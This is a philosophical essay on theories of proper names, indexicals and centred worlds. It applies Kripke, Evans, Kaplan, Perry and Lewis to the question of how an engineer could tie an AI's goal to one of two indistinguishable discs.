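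Putnam's elm example avoids the objection that the Oscars can't be exact duplicates because human bodies are largely water. Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech and had the same concept of both, yet his word "elm" referred to elms. A molecule-for-molecule duplicate of him, on a planet where the two words are switched, would mean beeches by "elm". Putnam explains this by a "division of linguistic labor", in which most speakers rely on a few experts who can tell the trees apart by examining them. No such expert could help the engineer, because no one could ever tell A from B by examining the discs themselves.

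The discs differ from Putnam's liquids in another way. On Putnam's account, a speaker can explain "water" by pointing at some liquid, and the word then applies to whatever is the same liquid as most of what people around the speaker have been calling "water". The corresponding rule for the discs, "whatever is the same kind of disc as this one", would apply to both A and B, so a name for A needs the stricter relation of being the very same disc. If Putnam is right, Twin Earth shows that matching speakers can refer to different things, but those things are of different kinds. *Meaning and Reference* comes closest to the engineer's problem in a remark about the word "I". When Putnam thinks "I have a headache", his duplicate on Twin Earth thinks the same words, but each is thinking about himself.

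### One program, two machines, two discs

The duplicate Earth of case 2 can supply what Putnam's example lacks. AI 1 is in the vault with A, and AI 2 is in the matching vault with B. Both machines run the same program and have bit-for-bit identical memories. In each vault, the engineer holds a disc up to the camera and types, "This disc is Alpha. Keep Alpha intact."

The camera of AI 1 records light from A as a file of images, and AI 1 attaches the symbol "Alpha" to that file. AI 2 does the same with light from B. No light from B has ever reached AI 1, and AI 1's engineer has never touched B. So the symbol in AI 1 is causally connected to A and to no other disc, although nothing inside AI 1 distinguishes it from AI 2. On Kripke's account, "Alpha" refers to A in AI 1 and to B in AI 2.

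Kripke was sympathetic to treating a word that names two different things as two names that sound the same. He suggested that a difference in what they refer to is enough to make them different names. "Aristotle" can therefore count as one name when it refers to the philosopher and another when it refers to the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis.

The two machines seem to refer to different discs, though a sceptic could say that both refer to both discs, or to neither. Suppose a meteorite hits only our Earth and destroys A. Until the camera detects the loss, both machines hold the record "Alpha is intact". It seems right to say that this record is false in AI 1 and true in AI 2. If the two engineers later spoke by radio, one could say "Alpha is gone" and the other "Alpha is fine" without disagreeing. If the name stood for the same thing in both vaults, one of them would have to be wrong.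 The sceptic can still deny that a symbol in a machine refers to anything, but would then have to explain the engineers' conversation in some other way.

In case 1, a causal chain to A is useful even though a description is available. The engineer can refer to A as "the disc in the vault" only while they know where A is, or where it was at some given time. An engineer who handled A years ago and has forgotten where can still refer to it by name.

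Studying one of the machines on its own could not reveal which disc its goal concerns. An auditor could read every line of AI 1's code and question it for a week, but the same tests on AI 2 would give the same results. The auditor would have to trace the cable to the camera and find out what had been in front of it. Raatikainen makes a similar point about 1750, when no observation of how people used the word "water" could have revealed that it had different meanings on the two planets.

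### Starting a chain in the symmetrical universe

Black's original universe contains only two spheres, so nobody is there to name anything and no causal chain begins. The symmetrical universe of case 3 can contain people, but each person has a duplicate in the other half. If an engineer gives A a name, the duplicate engineer gives B a name.

We can state the limits of causal contact precisely using the half-turn π, which takes each thing to its counterpart in the other half. Suppose a record *r* came from disc A and not from disc B. The half-turn preserves the relation "came from", so π(*r*) came from B and not from A, and must be a different record from *r*. A record that comes from only one disc must therefore lie to one side of the axis and have a twin that comes from the other disc.

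An engineer in A's half can therefore start a causal chain to A alone, but only because the engineer is already on A's side. An AI on the axis is on neither side, and to keep the universe symmetrical it would need a second camera facing the opposite way. Every image of A would then arrive with a matching image of B. Nothing could make the AI's name "Alpha" stand for A and not B unless something first broke the symmetry. A radioactive atom could break it by decaying in one of the AI's two arms, causing that arm to reach out and touch a disc. The AI could then have a name for the disc it touched, but before the atom decayed, no fact about the AI or its surroundings would have tied its goal to that disc.

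### Writing the chain into the formula

The causal chain determines which disc "Alpha" refers to simply by existing. The engineer doesn't need to know how light travels from the disc to the camera, and neither the engineer nor the AI has to describe any part of the chain. The formula contains the symbol "Alpha" but not the chain, so a stranger given a copy of the formula on a clean sheet of paper could not work out from it which disc the formula concerns.

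A careful engineer might therefore want to write down what fixes the reference, for example by replacing "Alpha" with "the disc that caused a record". In symbols, the AI's goal becomes the survival of the only *x* that satisfies

Disc(*x*) ∧ ∃*r* (Record(*r*) ∧ Caused(*x*, *r*))

Causing a record is a relation like any other, so the theorem about automorphisms applies to it. In case 3, A and B both satisfy the formula, and in case 2 they do too, because each has caused a record in its own vault. Adding links to the formula, such as the camera's model or the engineer's exact words, doesn't help, because the other chain has matching links.

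| Situation | What a name with an existing chain refers to | What fits "the disc that caused a record" |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1, only A recorded | A | A |
| Case 1, both recorded | A, if the engineer named A | A and B |
| Case 2, AI in A's vault | A | A and B |
| Case 3, AI in A's half | A | A and B |
| Case 3, AI on the axis that has seen both | neither disc in particular | A and B |

"The disc that caused *this* record" does better, but only if the indexical "this" already picks out one record. Instead of a name for the disc, the engineer would need a way to point at the record, much as "the disc nearest to that pebble" needed a name for the pebble.

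But a chain that nobody has described is not enough to steer the AI, because the AI chooses its actions by calculation, and the chain can affect the calculation only through the traces it has left in the machine. If both AIs were switched off for a night and somebody swapped the discs between the two Earths, AI 1 would guard B in the morning exactly as it would have guarded A. On Kripke's account, its goal would still be about A, at least at first, and it would be failing at that goal with no way to notice. If someone told it about the swap, it could set off to recover A only by representing the chain starting from itself, with A as the disc that produced its own old images. So the engineer may need both an actual causal link, to fix which disc the goal is about, and a description that starts from the AI's own records, to let the AI find that disc again.

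### Causal descriptivism

Some philosophers think the causal theory can be turned back into a description theory, and Kripke reports an argument from Robert Nozick that seems to guarantee this. Suppose a correct theory of reference says that a name *N* refers to an object *x* exactly when some condition Φ(*N*, *x*) holds, and that the condition can be stated without using the notion of reference. Then the bearer of the name is the only object that satisfies the description "the *x* such that Φ(*N*, *x*)". Kripke answered that he had no such theory and doubted one exists. If one did, its description would be nothing like the descriptions of famous deeds that Frege, Russell and Searle had in mind.

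*The Fruits of the Causal Theory of Reference* describes causal descriptivists as trying to save the traditional account of meaning by building Kripke's causal chains into it. Raatikainen lists Lewis, in *Putnam's Paradox*, Kroon, in *Causal descriptivism*, and Frank Jackson as supporters of the view. In Raatikainen's formulation, a speaker who uses the name *N* associates it with the description "the entity standing in relation *R* to my current use of the name *N*", where *R* is whatever relation the causal theorist considers correct. This handles the case of Gödel and Schmidt, because the right kind of chain leads from our uses of "Gödel" to Gödel.

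*In Defense of Historical Chain-Descriptivism* makes a related proposal, in which each speaker associates a name with the description "the thing meant by the person I learned this name from". The speaker in Kripke's Cicero example could use this description without remembering that the person was Smith.

Defenders of the causal theory have two main answers, which Raatikainen takes from Devitt and Kim Sterelny. The first is that hardly anyone who uses a name has a theory of reference, let alone the complete and correct one that the description requires. Causal descriptivists could reply that speakers know the theory the way they know grammar, since they can tell whom "Gödel" refers to in Kripke's story without being able to say why. The second answer is that the description is redundant. If relation *R* joins the name to the object, *R* is enough to explain why the name refers to it, even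 if nobody associates a description with the name.

The second answer seems stronger, and the case of the two discs strengthens it further. The causal descriptivist's description contains the words "my current use". Without those words, as in "the entity standing in relation *R* to a use of 'Alpha'", it would fit both A and B in case 2. When AI 1 uses the full description, it fits only A, but that is because "my" already connects it to one of the two machines. Nozick's argument has the same gap, because the condition Φ(*N*, *x*) singles out A only if *N* is a particular use of "Alpha", and a formula made up of general terms can't specify which use. So even if causal descriptivists are right about how people use names, the engineer couldn't write their description in such a formula, although the swapped AI could use it to search for its disc.

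Smit (2024) rejects both causal theories and description theories, arguing that both are false if a name refers to what speakers conventionally use it to refer to. A convention among the engineer's colleagues to call A "Alpha" could settle what the name means in the laboratory. But the colleagues would need some way of referring to A before they could have that convention, and their counterparts on the duplicate Earth have a matching convention about B.

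### Disc, surface, material or data

Causal contact can rule out B but still leave it unclear what the engineer has named. Light reaches the camera from A's surface, the engineer's fingers touch the plastic that A is made of, and the drive reads A's data. "Alpha" could stand for the surface, the plastic, the data or the whole disc. Philosophers call this the qua problem, from the Latin for "as", because the answer depends on whether the engineer named the thing in front of the camera as a disc, as a piece of plastic or as a set of data.

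Philosophers have discussed the problem of what pointing picks out mostly for kinds. A single tiger is also an Indochinese tiger, a feline, a mammal and a striped animal, so pointing at it does not settle what "tiger" applies to. Putnam's remedy was a "marker", a category word that the speaker states or assumes, as in "this *liquid* is water". Devitt and Sterelny accept that people who introduce proper names also need a category, such as "animal" or "material object", and concede that their theory is therefore partly descriptive. Raatikainen thinks this weakens the causal theory only slightly, because a word like "animal" is far too general to determine the reference by itself.

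For a goal, the choice of category can matter as much as the choice of disc:

| What "Alpha" stands for | A melts | Someone wipes A's data | Someone replaces A's outer coating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The disc | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Its surface | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The material it is made of | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Its data, as a pattern | 1 | 1 | 1 |

(A score of 1 means that Alpha survives. The table assumes that B stays intact throughout, and that wiping A leaves its surface as it was.)

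The problem of duplicates returns in the bottom row. A and B carry the same pattern of data, so an AI whose goal concerns the pattern can let A melt as long as B survives. The goal would not distinguish between the discs, even though the engineer had pointed at the right one.

The engineer can rule out that reading by adding Disc(Alpha) to the specification. "Disc" is a general term that also fits B, but this causes no problem here because the contact has already excluded B.

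Examples can also help. Raatikainen describes a proposal by Kyle Stanford and Philip Kitcher in which the people who introduce a word for a kind use a range of samples together with foils, which are things the word is not meant to apply to. The engineer could show the AI a tape with the same data and a lump of the same plastic, and say neither is Alpha. The tape rules out the pattern of data, which it also carries. The lump rules out the type of plastic but not the particular plastic in A, which exists only there, so the engineer still has to say "disc" to rule that out.

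## When the causal chain leads to the wrong object, 1973 to the present

According to Isaac Taylor's 1898 book on place names, "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland, and a garbled form of the name came to be used for the island after Marco Polo misunderstood a report from Malay or Arab sailors. In *The Causal Theory of Names* (1973), the philosopher Gareth Evans used this story to object to the causal theory. Polo meant to use the name as the sailors did, and his readers meant to use it as he did. If a name refers to whatever lies at the origin of its chain of uses, "Madagascar" should still refer to part of the mainland, but it now refers to the island.

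Kripke's example of calling a pet aardvark "Napoleon" doesn't help the theory here, because that speaker has decided to give the name a new bearer, while nobody decided to rename the island. In *The Vagaries of Reference*, Michaelson (2022) reconstructs the objection as a case where every link in the chain preserves reference by the theory's own standard, yet the last speaker refers to something other than what the first speaker named. The theory implies that this can't happen.

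Evans also imagined a case in which two mothers name their babies, a nurse accidentally switches them, and nobody ever notices. One baby grows up as "Jack" because a mother gave that name to the other. On the simple chain theory, when his friends say "Jack", they refer to the other man, whom most of them have never met.

A defender of the causal theory could require each speaker to succeed in keeping the reference, not merely intend to. Noonan's *The Problem of Reference Change* quotes Michael Dummett's reply that the theory then becomes true but "hardly illuminating". If one speaker refers to A, and the next succeeds in referring to the same thing, then of course the next refers to A, however the name passed between them.

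Sainsbury (2025), in *"Adequate Ideas" and Proper Names*, accepts a requirement of this kind and denies that names ever change their reference. On this view, Polo tried to join the sailors' practice and failed, and the adults around the switched babies accidentally started a second name that sounds like the first. This keeps the chain theory consistent, but the theory still needs an account of when an attempt to join a practice fails, which Sainsbury admits is harder to give than one might expect. The engineer's question also remains mostly unanswered. If there can be two names spelled "Alpha", one for disc A and one for disc B, something has to determine which of them the AI's goal contains.

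### Whether the history has to be true

Taylor's account is doubtful. Burgess (2014), in *Madagascar revisited*, places the decisive shift in the 16th century instead of the 17th. According to a historian's notes on Polo, available through the Digital Silk Road Project, neither the name nor the description in Polo's book applies to the island, and Polo was repeating hearsay. The name was a mistaken form of Mogadishu, and a clerical error in the manuscripts "gave the great island its name for evermore". Europeans first called the island San Lorenzo. The misapplied name goes back at least to Ramusio, a 16th-century Venetian editor of travellers' accounts.

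Michaelson supplies part of the history between Polo and Ramusio. For several hundred years European mapmakers drew a large island off East Africa and labelled it "Madagascar" because of Polo's book. The Portuguese captain Diogo Dias came upon the real island around 1500 and called it Saint Lawrence, although his maps probably showed the name "Madagascar". Someone matched the label to the real island only later.

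So Polo probably never applied the name to the island. But even in the corrected history, the name's reference changed by mistake, through errors by both copyists and mapmakers. The objection doesn't depend on the story being true, because the simple chain theory implies that reference can't change unintentionally, and an imaginary case is enough to test that. Sainsbury rejects the objection for other reasons but agrees that the example works equally well as fiction.

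### The dominant source of information

Evans thought Kripke had put the causal link in the wrong place. According to the University of Washington's *Evans*, a set of lecture notes on the 1973 paper, Kripke's link runs from the naming of an object to later uses of the name, while Evans's runs from the object itself to the information speakers associate with the name. On Evans's account, "Madagascar" names the island because the island is the main source of the beliefs people now associate with the name.

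Information can come from an object without fitting it. Evans compared reference with sight: a person doesn't see an object that perfectly matches their visual impressions unless it also caused them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his question about what makes somebody in love with one identical twin rather than the other. Evans answered that it could not be a specification in the lover's mind, and that God could look there without seeing which twin the person loved. Similarly, everything the AI has recorded about disc A is also true of its duplicate, disc B, but A produced the records.

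Information associated with one name often comes from several objects, so Evans said that the name refers to the *dominant* source. In one of his examples, an impostor takes Napoleon's place. If the switch happened while Napoleon was an unknown officer, most of what we know comes from the impostor, and we should say that Napoleon impersonated an officer and then rose to power. If it happened at the end of Napoleon's career, we should say that someone impersonated him and, perhaps, that he missed Waterloo.

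In another example, a youth nicknamed "Turnip" leaves a village. Decades later a stranger settles nearby as a hermit, and the older villagers mistake him for Turnip. After they die, the younger villagers go on using the name for the hermit. If the elders handed down little about the youth, the name comes to refer to the hermit. But if they passed on stories that matter a great deal to the younger villagers, the name may still refer to the youth.

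It isn't obvious how to measure dominance. Noonan reads Evans as measuring it entirely by how speakers would react to the truth. On that reading, the name still refers to the youth if the villagers, on hearing what happened, would say that the hermit isn't Turnip. A simpler reading would count how much information came from each object, but it has trouble with a case in Yang (2017), *On Causal Theories of Proper Names*. A reclusive novelist invents the life of an author called "J. D. Salinger", unaware that a real author has that name, and a publisher sells the book as a true biography. Most of what the public believes about Salinger then comes from the novelist, but surely the public has not started talking about the novelist. Yang takes this to count against Evans. On Noonan's reading it need not, because readers who learned of the fraud would say that they had been wrong about Salinger.

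Noonan instead objects that Evans's theory is hard to distinguish from causal descriptivism. A descriptivist can also let speakers' reactions decide which descriptions matter most, and will then pick the same object as Evans. But with duplicate discs, the descriptivist would again need a word for pointing, such as "these" in "the disc that caused most of *these* records".

### Devitt's repeated groundings and Kripke's reply

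Michael Devitt, who published his development of Kripke's picture in 1981, kept the idea that people attach a name to an object by perceiving it. But in his article for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he says that a name is typically "grounded" in its bearer on many occasions after the first. A mother who says "Jack" while looking at her child grounds the name again. When enough speakers have grounded a name in a new object over a long enough time, the name comes to refer to that object, usually after a period in which it doesn't definitely refer to either one.

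Michaelson objects that this amounts to a voting scheme, which must specify how much old uses count relative to recent ones, and how much more a use counts when the object is present than when it is absent. If the scheme discounts old uses steeply, names become unstable, but if it discounts them only slightly, sailors who had lived on the island for months and called it "Madagascar" every day would still have been saying false things about the mainland.

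Kripke's answer to Evans, in a discussion published in 1974, relies on a distinction between what a name means and what a speaker is using it to talk about. Suppose two people see Jones raking leaves, mistake him for Smith, and say, "Smith is raking leaves." The name still stands for Smith, because they have a general intention to use it for Smith. But they also have a specific intention to talk about the man in front of them, who is Jones. As Noonan reports, Kripke suggested that such a specific intention can become habitual across a community. It then overrides the original intention, and tracing the chain back past that point gives the wrong answer. Kripke acknowledged that the proposal was vague.

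It also leaves a puzzle about why "Madagascar" changed its referent while "Gödel", in Kripke's story of the stolen theorem, still refers to Gödel. Burgess appeals to the difference between intentions about a particular thing and intentions about whatever fits a description. As Noonan describes the proposal, later users of "Madagascar" were acquainted with the island, directly or through others, but nobody who uses "Gödel" in Kripke's story is acquainted with Schmidt. Noonan replies that acquaintance can't be essential, since people can also introduce a name by description. If Burgess is right, though, a camera pointed at B would do more to shift the AI's name to B than any number of written reports that happen to fit B.

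### A disc swapped on day 10

The following example is invented, and none of these philosophers discusses it. On day 0, an engineer shows the AI disc A, names it "Alpha", and gives the AI the goal of keeping Alpha intact. The AI inspects the disc once a day from day 1. On day 10, after the inspection, someone secretly takes A away and puts disc B in its place. The AI inspects B every day from day 11 to day 100 and adds the results to its file on Alpha.

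Counting contacts makes Evans's idea exact, though it is cruder than what he had in mind. By the end of day 10, the AI has had eleven contacts with A, the naming and ten inspections. After the swap, it has had *d* − 10 contacts with B by the end of day *d*. The counts are equal on day 21, and B has more from day 22. But the naming might deserve more weight than an inspection. If it counts as much as *w* inspections, B outweighs A only when *d* > 20 + *w*. Contacts might also count for less as they age.

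| How contacts count | First day on which B outweighs A |
|---|---|
| All equally | Day 22 |
| The naming counts as 50 inspections | Day 71 |
| All start equal and lose a tenth of their weight each day | Day 15 |
| All start equal and lose half their weight each day | Day 11 |

Each rule gives a definite day, but the idea of a dominant source gives no reason to prefer one rule over another. If the AI's reaction decides the matter instead, someone would have to tell it about the swap and see what it did. One program might conclude that this disc isn't Alpha, and another that Alpha arrived on day 10. On this reading neither would be mistaken, because the program's reaction determines which disc is dominant.

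| Account | Day 11 | Day 50 | Day 100 | Moment of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple chain theory | A | A | A | None |
| Evans, counting contacts equally | A | B | B | Day 22 |
| Evans, by reaction to the truth | The disc the AI would accept as Alpha | The same test | The same test | Only if the AI's reaction changes on a definite day |
| Devitt | A | Perhaps neither definitely | Probably B | None that is definite |
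| Kripke's reply | A | B, if the new use has become a common habit | Probably B | None that is definite |
| Michaelson | A in the old practice, B in the new one | The same | B alone, if the old practice has died out | The new practice starts on day 11, but the old one has no clear end |

Michaelson's answer, called Futurism, is that a mistaken use of a name can turn out to have been an accidental naming if a practice grows from it. Other events also have features that depend on what happens afterwards. Louis Armstrong's improvised singing on one record was the first scat music only because other singers took it up. If someone had put A back on day 12, the AI's use of "Alpha" on day 11 would have been just a mistake. Because B stayed, that use began a new practice while also continuing the old one, at least on the version Michaelson prefers. This may be a reasonable way to describe the history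 of a word, but it is awkward for a goal, because an AI that has to choose between saving A and saving B on day 11 can't wait to see which practice catches on.

Later inspections do not seem to change what the engineer meant by the formula written on day 0. Similarly, if Jack's grandfather had left money to "Jack" in a will signed before the nurse's mistake, the will would presumably still concern the first baby. But the AI also has a working symbol, which it reads every morning and links to a growing file, and this symbol guides what it does. The formula and the symbol can refer to different objects, so "the AI's goal" may mean either the formula or the symbol.

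### Whether the AI could notice the change

Suppose a second AI has the same history as the first, except that nobody swaps the discs. If the swap leaves no trace, the two AIs have the same memories on day 100, so any test of memory gives the same result for both, as it did for the machines on the two Earths. If that result is a change of reference, it is wrong about the second AI, whose disc never moved, and if it is no change, it is wrong about the first AI on every account in which that AI's goal now refers to B.

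Philosophers call the human version of this problem "slow switching". In Michaelson's example, someone carries Olop, a hermit on Madagascar, to an exact copy of the island on Twin Earth during the night. Olop notices nothing and goes on saying "Madagascar". Following Tyler Burge's *Individualism and Self-Knowledge* (1988), Michaelson takes the usual verdict to be that Olop's word will come to refer to the copy, but only after quite some time.

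Burge argued that people in this position still know what they are thinking. The thought "I am thinking that water is wet" contains the thought it describes, so any change in what "water" refers to affects both. Paul Boghossian's *Content and Self-Knowledge* (1989) raised a problem about memory. Suppose the traveller learns that switches have been taking place, but not when. They can't say whether last year's thoughts were about water or its twin, although they seem to have forgotten nothing. Boghossian argued that if they don't know now and haven't forgotten, they apparently never knew.

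Burge's point carries over easily to the AI. "My goal is about Alpha" is true on both day 5 and day 100, whichever disc "Alpha" stands for. But because the sentence stays true through any swap, it can't help the AI detect one. An engineer would want the AI to know whether its goals on day 5 and day 100 concern the same disc, and Boghossian's difficulty is about this knowledge. Devitt accepts that, on the causal theory, the chains that fix what a name refers to are probably beyond an ordinary speaker's knowledge.

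Evans came to think that a person needs more than a causal link to think about an object. *The Varieties of Reference*, published in 1982 after his death, describes a man who saw two indistinguishable steel balls on different occasions and has completely forgotten one of them. His remaining memory comes from just one ball, but Evans held that he has no thought about that ball in particular, because he can't distinguish it from the other. Evans called the view that a causal link is enough the Photograph Model, because a photograph is of whichever object produced it, even if nobody can tell that object from a duplicate.

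Hilary Putnam, reviewing the book in the London Review of Books in 1983, found this unconvincing. He said that, by the same reasoning, a person who remembers an eagle flying past but not which way they were looking has had no thought about the eagle. John McDowell, who edited the book, replied that Putnam had applied Evans's account of perception to a case of memory. Sainsbury sides with the Photograph Model and sees no justification for requiring the man to know which ball his memory came from. In *Understanding Evans*, Grush (2018) stresses that Evans applied the stricter requirement to thought, not language, so a speaker could use a public name with the right history to refer to something they could not think about.

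On day 100 the AI can find B, because B is in front of the camera, but it cannot find A. By Evans's later standard, it can think about B as "this disc" but may only be able to use a name for A. It can still represent A as the disc that produced its old images. Evans assumed that the man would not think of his ball that way. According to Putnam, Evans would have dismissed such a description anyway, on the grounds that it shows only how one might come to have a thought about the ball.

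### Redirecting a goal through later contact

Suppose a thief makes the swap. On every account the AI guards B on day 11, because the two discs look the same to it. The accounts differ over what it has reason to do when someone shows it a recording of the theft on day 100. If the first naming fixes its goal, it has been failing since day 10 and should try to get A back. If the goal follows the dominant source, with all contacts counting equally, the AI has been succeeding since day 22, and A is just a disc that used to be on the shelf. The thief has redirected the goal without reading or changing a line of code, by controlling what the camera saw and waiting twelve days. (Alignment researchers later studied copies that somebody makes on purpose to mislead an AI about its objective.)

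Evans's later account offers some protection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, by 1982 he held that most speakers refer to an object by deferring to a core group who know it. If the AI defers to engineers who know A and still call it "Alpha", its own inspections of B won't make the name refer to B. The thief would also have to fool the engineers for long enough to change how they use the name.

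If the first naming fixes the goal's object, nothing that happens to the shelf after day 0 can change it. But a swap the night before would put B in front of the engineer at the naming and fix the goal on B permanently. The goal can also persist after everyone has stopped wanting it. If a technician found a fault in the shelf after day 0, the technician might move A to a box and put B in its place as an honest repair. Years later, the staff have changed, everyone in the laboratory calls B "Alpha", and A is in a landfill. An AI that followed the first naming would learn this history and leave B unguarded while it dug for A. Nobody would want that, just as nobody who reads about Polo's mistake starts using "Madagascar" for the mainland.

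An engineer who does want the AI to stay with A can add the clause "Alpha is the disc that this symbol stood for on day 0" to the goal. Later inspections can't change what the symbol stood for on that day, even if they change what it stands for now. But the clause, like the description "the disc that caused this record", works only if "this" already refers to something in one particular machine.

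## Pointing and first-person reference, from 1977

Strawson's way of distinguishing a thing from its distant copies also relied on words such as "this". *Demonstratives*, by the philosopher David Kaplan (1977), explains how such words refer to particular objects, using a theory Kaplan thought too obvious to be controversial.

For Kaplan, the meaning of an indexical, such as "I", "now" or "that", is a rule that determines what it refers to in a given context. "I" refers to the speaker, even if he points at somebody else while saying it. "This" and "that" usually need a gesture as well, though a shout of "Stop that man" needs none if only one man is rushing to the door. A gesture can fail by indicating more than one thing, as when someone points at two intertwined vines and says "that vine", or an engineer waves at two discs in a heap and says "this disc".

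### The rule and the object it yields

Kaplan calls the rule the expression's *character*, and what the rule yields on a particular occasion its *content*. Both can be written as functions:

character: context of use → content

content: possible situation → object

When the engineer points at disc A and says "this disc", the first function gives A itself as the content. The second function then returns A for every possible situation.

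Kaplan argues for this with an example. He points at Paul and says, "He now lives in Princeton, New Jersey." If Paul and Charles had disguised themselves as each other and changed places, the same gesture would have picked out Charles. But what Kaplan actually said was about Paul, so it would still have been true in that situation if Paul lived in Princeton. The rule therefore determines the object in the actual context and plays no further part in whether the remark is true in other situations. "I do not exist" shows this too, because it is true of situations where there is no speaker for the rule to pick out.

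"This disc", said while pointing at A, is therefore rigid. It refers to A even in an outcome where the engineer points at B, or where nobody points at anything. Kaplan preferred the term "directly referential" because some mathematical descriptions also refer to the same number in every situation, but they do so because the number fits the description.

A goal can contain either the rule for picking out an object or the object itself. "The disc in front of me survives" could mean that whichever disc is in front of the AI at the end survives, which would permit the swap that a rigid name prevents. Kaplan invented "dthat" to exclude this reading. It turns a description into a term for whatever fits the description in the context of use, so "dthat [the disc in front of me]", used in the vault, refers to A from then on.

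A speaker needs to know very little about something to refer to it as "here", "now" or "this". A kidnapped heiress locked in the boot of a car can think "It is quiet here now" without knowing the place or the hour, and on Kaplan's view she still refers to both. Kaplan also remarks that only someone at the exact centre of the Sahara can call that spot "here", although it may have no other distinguishing feature. Similarly, the engineer can call A "this disc" without knowing anything that is true of A and false of B.

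### Why no description can replace "I"

Perry (1979) argues in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* that indexicals are not shorthand for descriptions that could be written out in full. Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was that shopper. He then stopped and rearranged the sack in his own cart.

He stopped because he believed "I am making a mess". The belief "John Perry is making a mess" would explain why he stopped only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which brings back the "I". Similarly, a description such as "the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi" would work only if he believed "I am that philosopher". The description might also not fit him. He might have shaved that morning and gone to a different supermarket, and forgotten both, but his belief that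 he was making a mess would still be true.

Pointing at the right person isn't enough either. If there had been mirrors at the ends of the aisle, Perry might have seen himself in one, taken the reflection for another shopper, and said truly, "He is making a mess." He would then have walked faster. Similarly, an AI that reads in the laboratory's records that unit 7 is leaking oil onto disc A will not move away from the disc unless it treats unit 7 as itself.

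Perry's solution is to separate the state a believer is in from what they believe. All the shoppers who are ready to say "I am making a mess" are in the same state, which is why we can predict that each will look in their own cart. But they believe different things, because each belief is about a different shopper. The state corresponds to Kaplan's "character", and what the shopper believes corresponds to his "content".

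Some philosophers deny that Perry's cases pose a special problem. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever claimed in 2013 that "the entire topic is an illusion", as quoted in *Some comments on Revisiting the Essential Indexical*, which defends Perry. Torre and Weber (2019), in *De Se Puzzles and Frege Puzzles*, describe an increasingly influential view that Perry's cases are just instances of an older puzzle of Gottlob Frege's, in which someone doesn't realise that the morning star and the evening star are the same planet. Torre and Weber reply that objective information can solve Frege's puzzle but can't by itself solve Perry's. The duplicate Earth supports their reply, because readers can learn from an astronomy book that both stars are Venus, but if identical copies of the book are on both Earths, they can't learn from it which Earth they are on. Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*,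 still maintains that there are essential indexicals in the sense he meant in 1979.

### Two gods who know everything except who they are

In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, Lewis (1979) imagines two gods who know every fact about what their world is like. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. If one found out, he would know more, but he would have learned nothing about what the world is like.

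The gods are not duplicates. Each fits a description that the other doesn't, so their problem isn't a lack of descriptions. Adding facts about thisness wouldn't help either. Suppose there is a second world exactly like theirs except that the gods have swapped places, and one god knows that he lives in the first world. Lewis points out that he might still be living on either of the two mountains in that world. Likewise, an AI can read in a labeled record that A survived and B did not, and still be unable to tell which disc is in front of it.

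Lewis argues that desires work the same way. The gods like their world exactly as it is. If one of them came to want to be the god on the tallest mountain, he would have a new desire without wanting the world to be any different. Lewis calls attitudes of this kind *de se*, Latin for "about oneself". Attitudes that concern only what the world is like are *de dicto*.

The formal device for describing such desires comes from W. V. Quine. In his example, a cat chased by a dog wants to be on a roof. Quine considered a world with many similar cats, one safe on a roof and another in a dog's jaws, and asked whether that world belongs among those the cat wants or those it fears. He suggested marking a point in each world, the centre of gravity of the cat's pineal gland. A world with a marked point is a centred world, and the cat wants the centred worlds whose marked point is in a cat on a roof. Quine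 did not adopt the theory in the end, but Lewis did, using an inhabitant of the world in place of the point.

### Scoring a world together with a position

According to Lewis, decision theory changes very little if goals become first-personal. An ordinary goal, U(*w*), scores a world *w*, while a first-person goal, U(*w*, *c*), scores *w* together with the inhabitant *c* whose position the agent occupies.

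Lewis illustrates this with Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac from an earlier paper by Perry. Lingens has worked out that he is lost either in the Stanford library, where the way out is down, or in the Widener library, where it is up, and he knows that another amnesiac is lost in the other building. In a world where both men go down, the one at Stanford gets out and the other doesn't, so whether the outcome is good for Lingens depends on which man he is. There are four sorts of world, because each man can go up or down, and Lingens could be either man in each, so his choice involves eight possibilities.

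For the discs, let *d*(*w*, *c*) be the disc that lay in *c*'s vault at the start of *w*. The engineer can then write

U(*w*, *c*) = 1 if *d*(*w*, *c*) survives in *w*, and 0 otherwise.

The formula doesn't name an object, because *c* is a variable. As before, AI 1 and AI 2 are the duplicate machines in the vaults with A and B.

| Outcome | U(*w*, AI 1) | U(*w*, AI 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Both survive | 1 | 1 |
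| Only A survives | 1 | 0 |
| Only B survives | 0 | 1 |
| Neither survives | 0 | 0 |

AI 1's scores are 1, 1, 0, 0, as the engineer wanted. No name-free function of *w* alone could produce these scores in the symmetrical universe.

The theorem about automorphisms still holds, but the half-turn now moves the agent along with the discs. A name-free formula has to give AI 1 the same score when only A survives as it gives AI 2 when only B survives, and this formula gives both a 1. But a name-free formula can now give AI 1 different scores in the two middle rows. By combining "the disc from my vault survives" with "the other disc survives", the engineer can give AI 1 any of the 16 possible columns of ones and zeros, up from eight. But AI 2 always gets the same column with the middle rows exchanged.

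The words "at the start" achieve most of what Kaplan's "dthat" would, because with them the AI gains nothing by moving the discs later. The two differ in imagined histories where B was in AI 1's vault from the beginning. In those histories, "this disc", said of A in the actual vault, would still refer to A, but *d*(*w*, *c*) would be B. The AI can't now change which disc was in its vault at the start, so this difference should rarely affect what it does.

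Perry had considered a similar device for beliefs, on which "I am making a mess" is true for some people at some times. He found it insufficient because he could believe that the sentence was true for the man in the mirror and still not stop. Similarly, AI 2 could calculate U(*w*, AI 1) correctly for every outcome without having any goal about A. The formula gives a machine a goal about A only if the machine uses its own position as the value of *c*. Adding the line "*c* is the machine running this program" doesn't ensure this, since the machine would still have to identify itself as that machine. At some point it has to simply use its own arm to act on the readings from its own camera. This is not hard to build, since even a thermostat regulates the room it is in without any record of which room that is.

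### The three cases again

In Case 1, where a single AI is in the vault with A, the first-person goal works. The description "the disc that lay in a vault at the start" also worked, but only the description requires the engineer to know that B is in a warehouse and not in a second vault.

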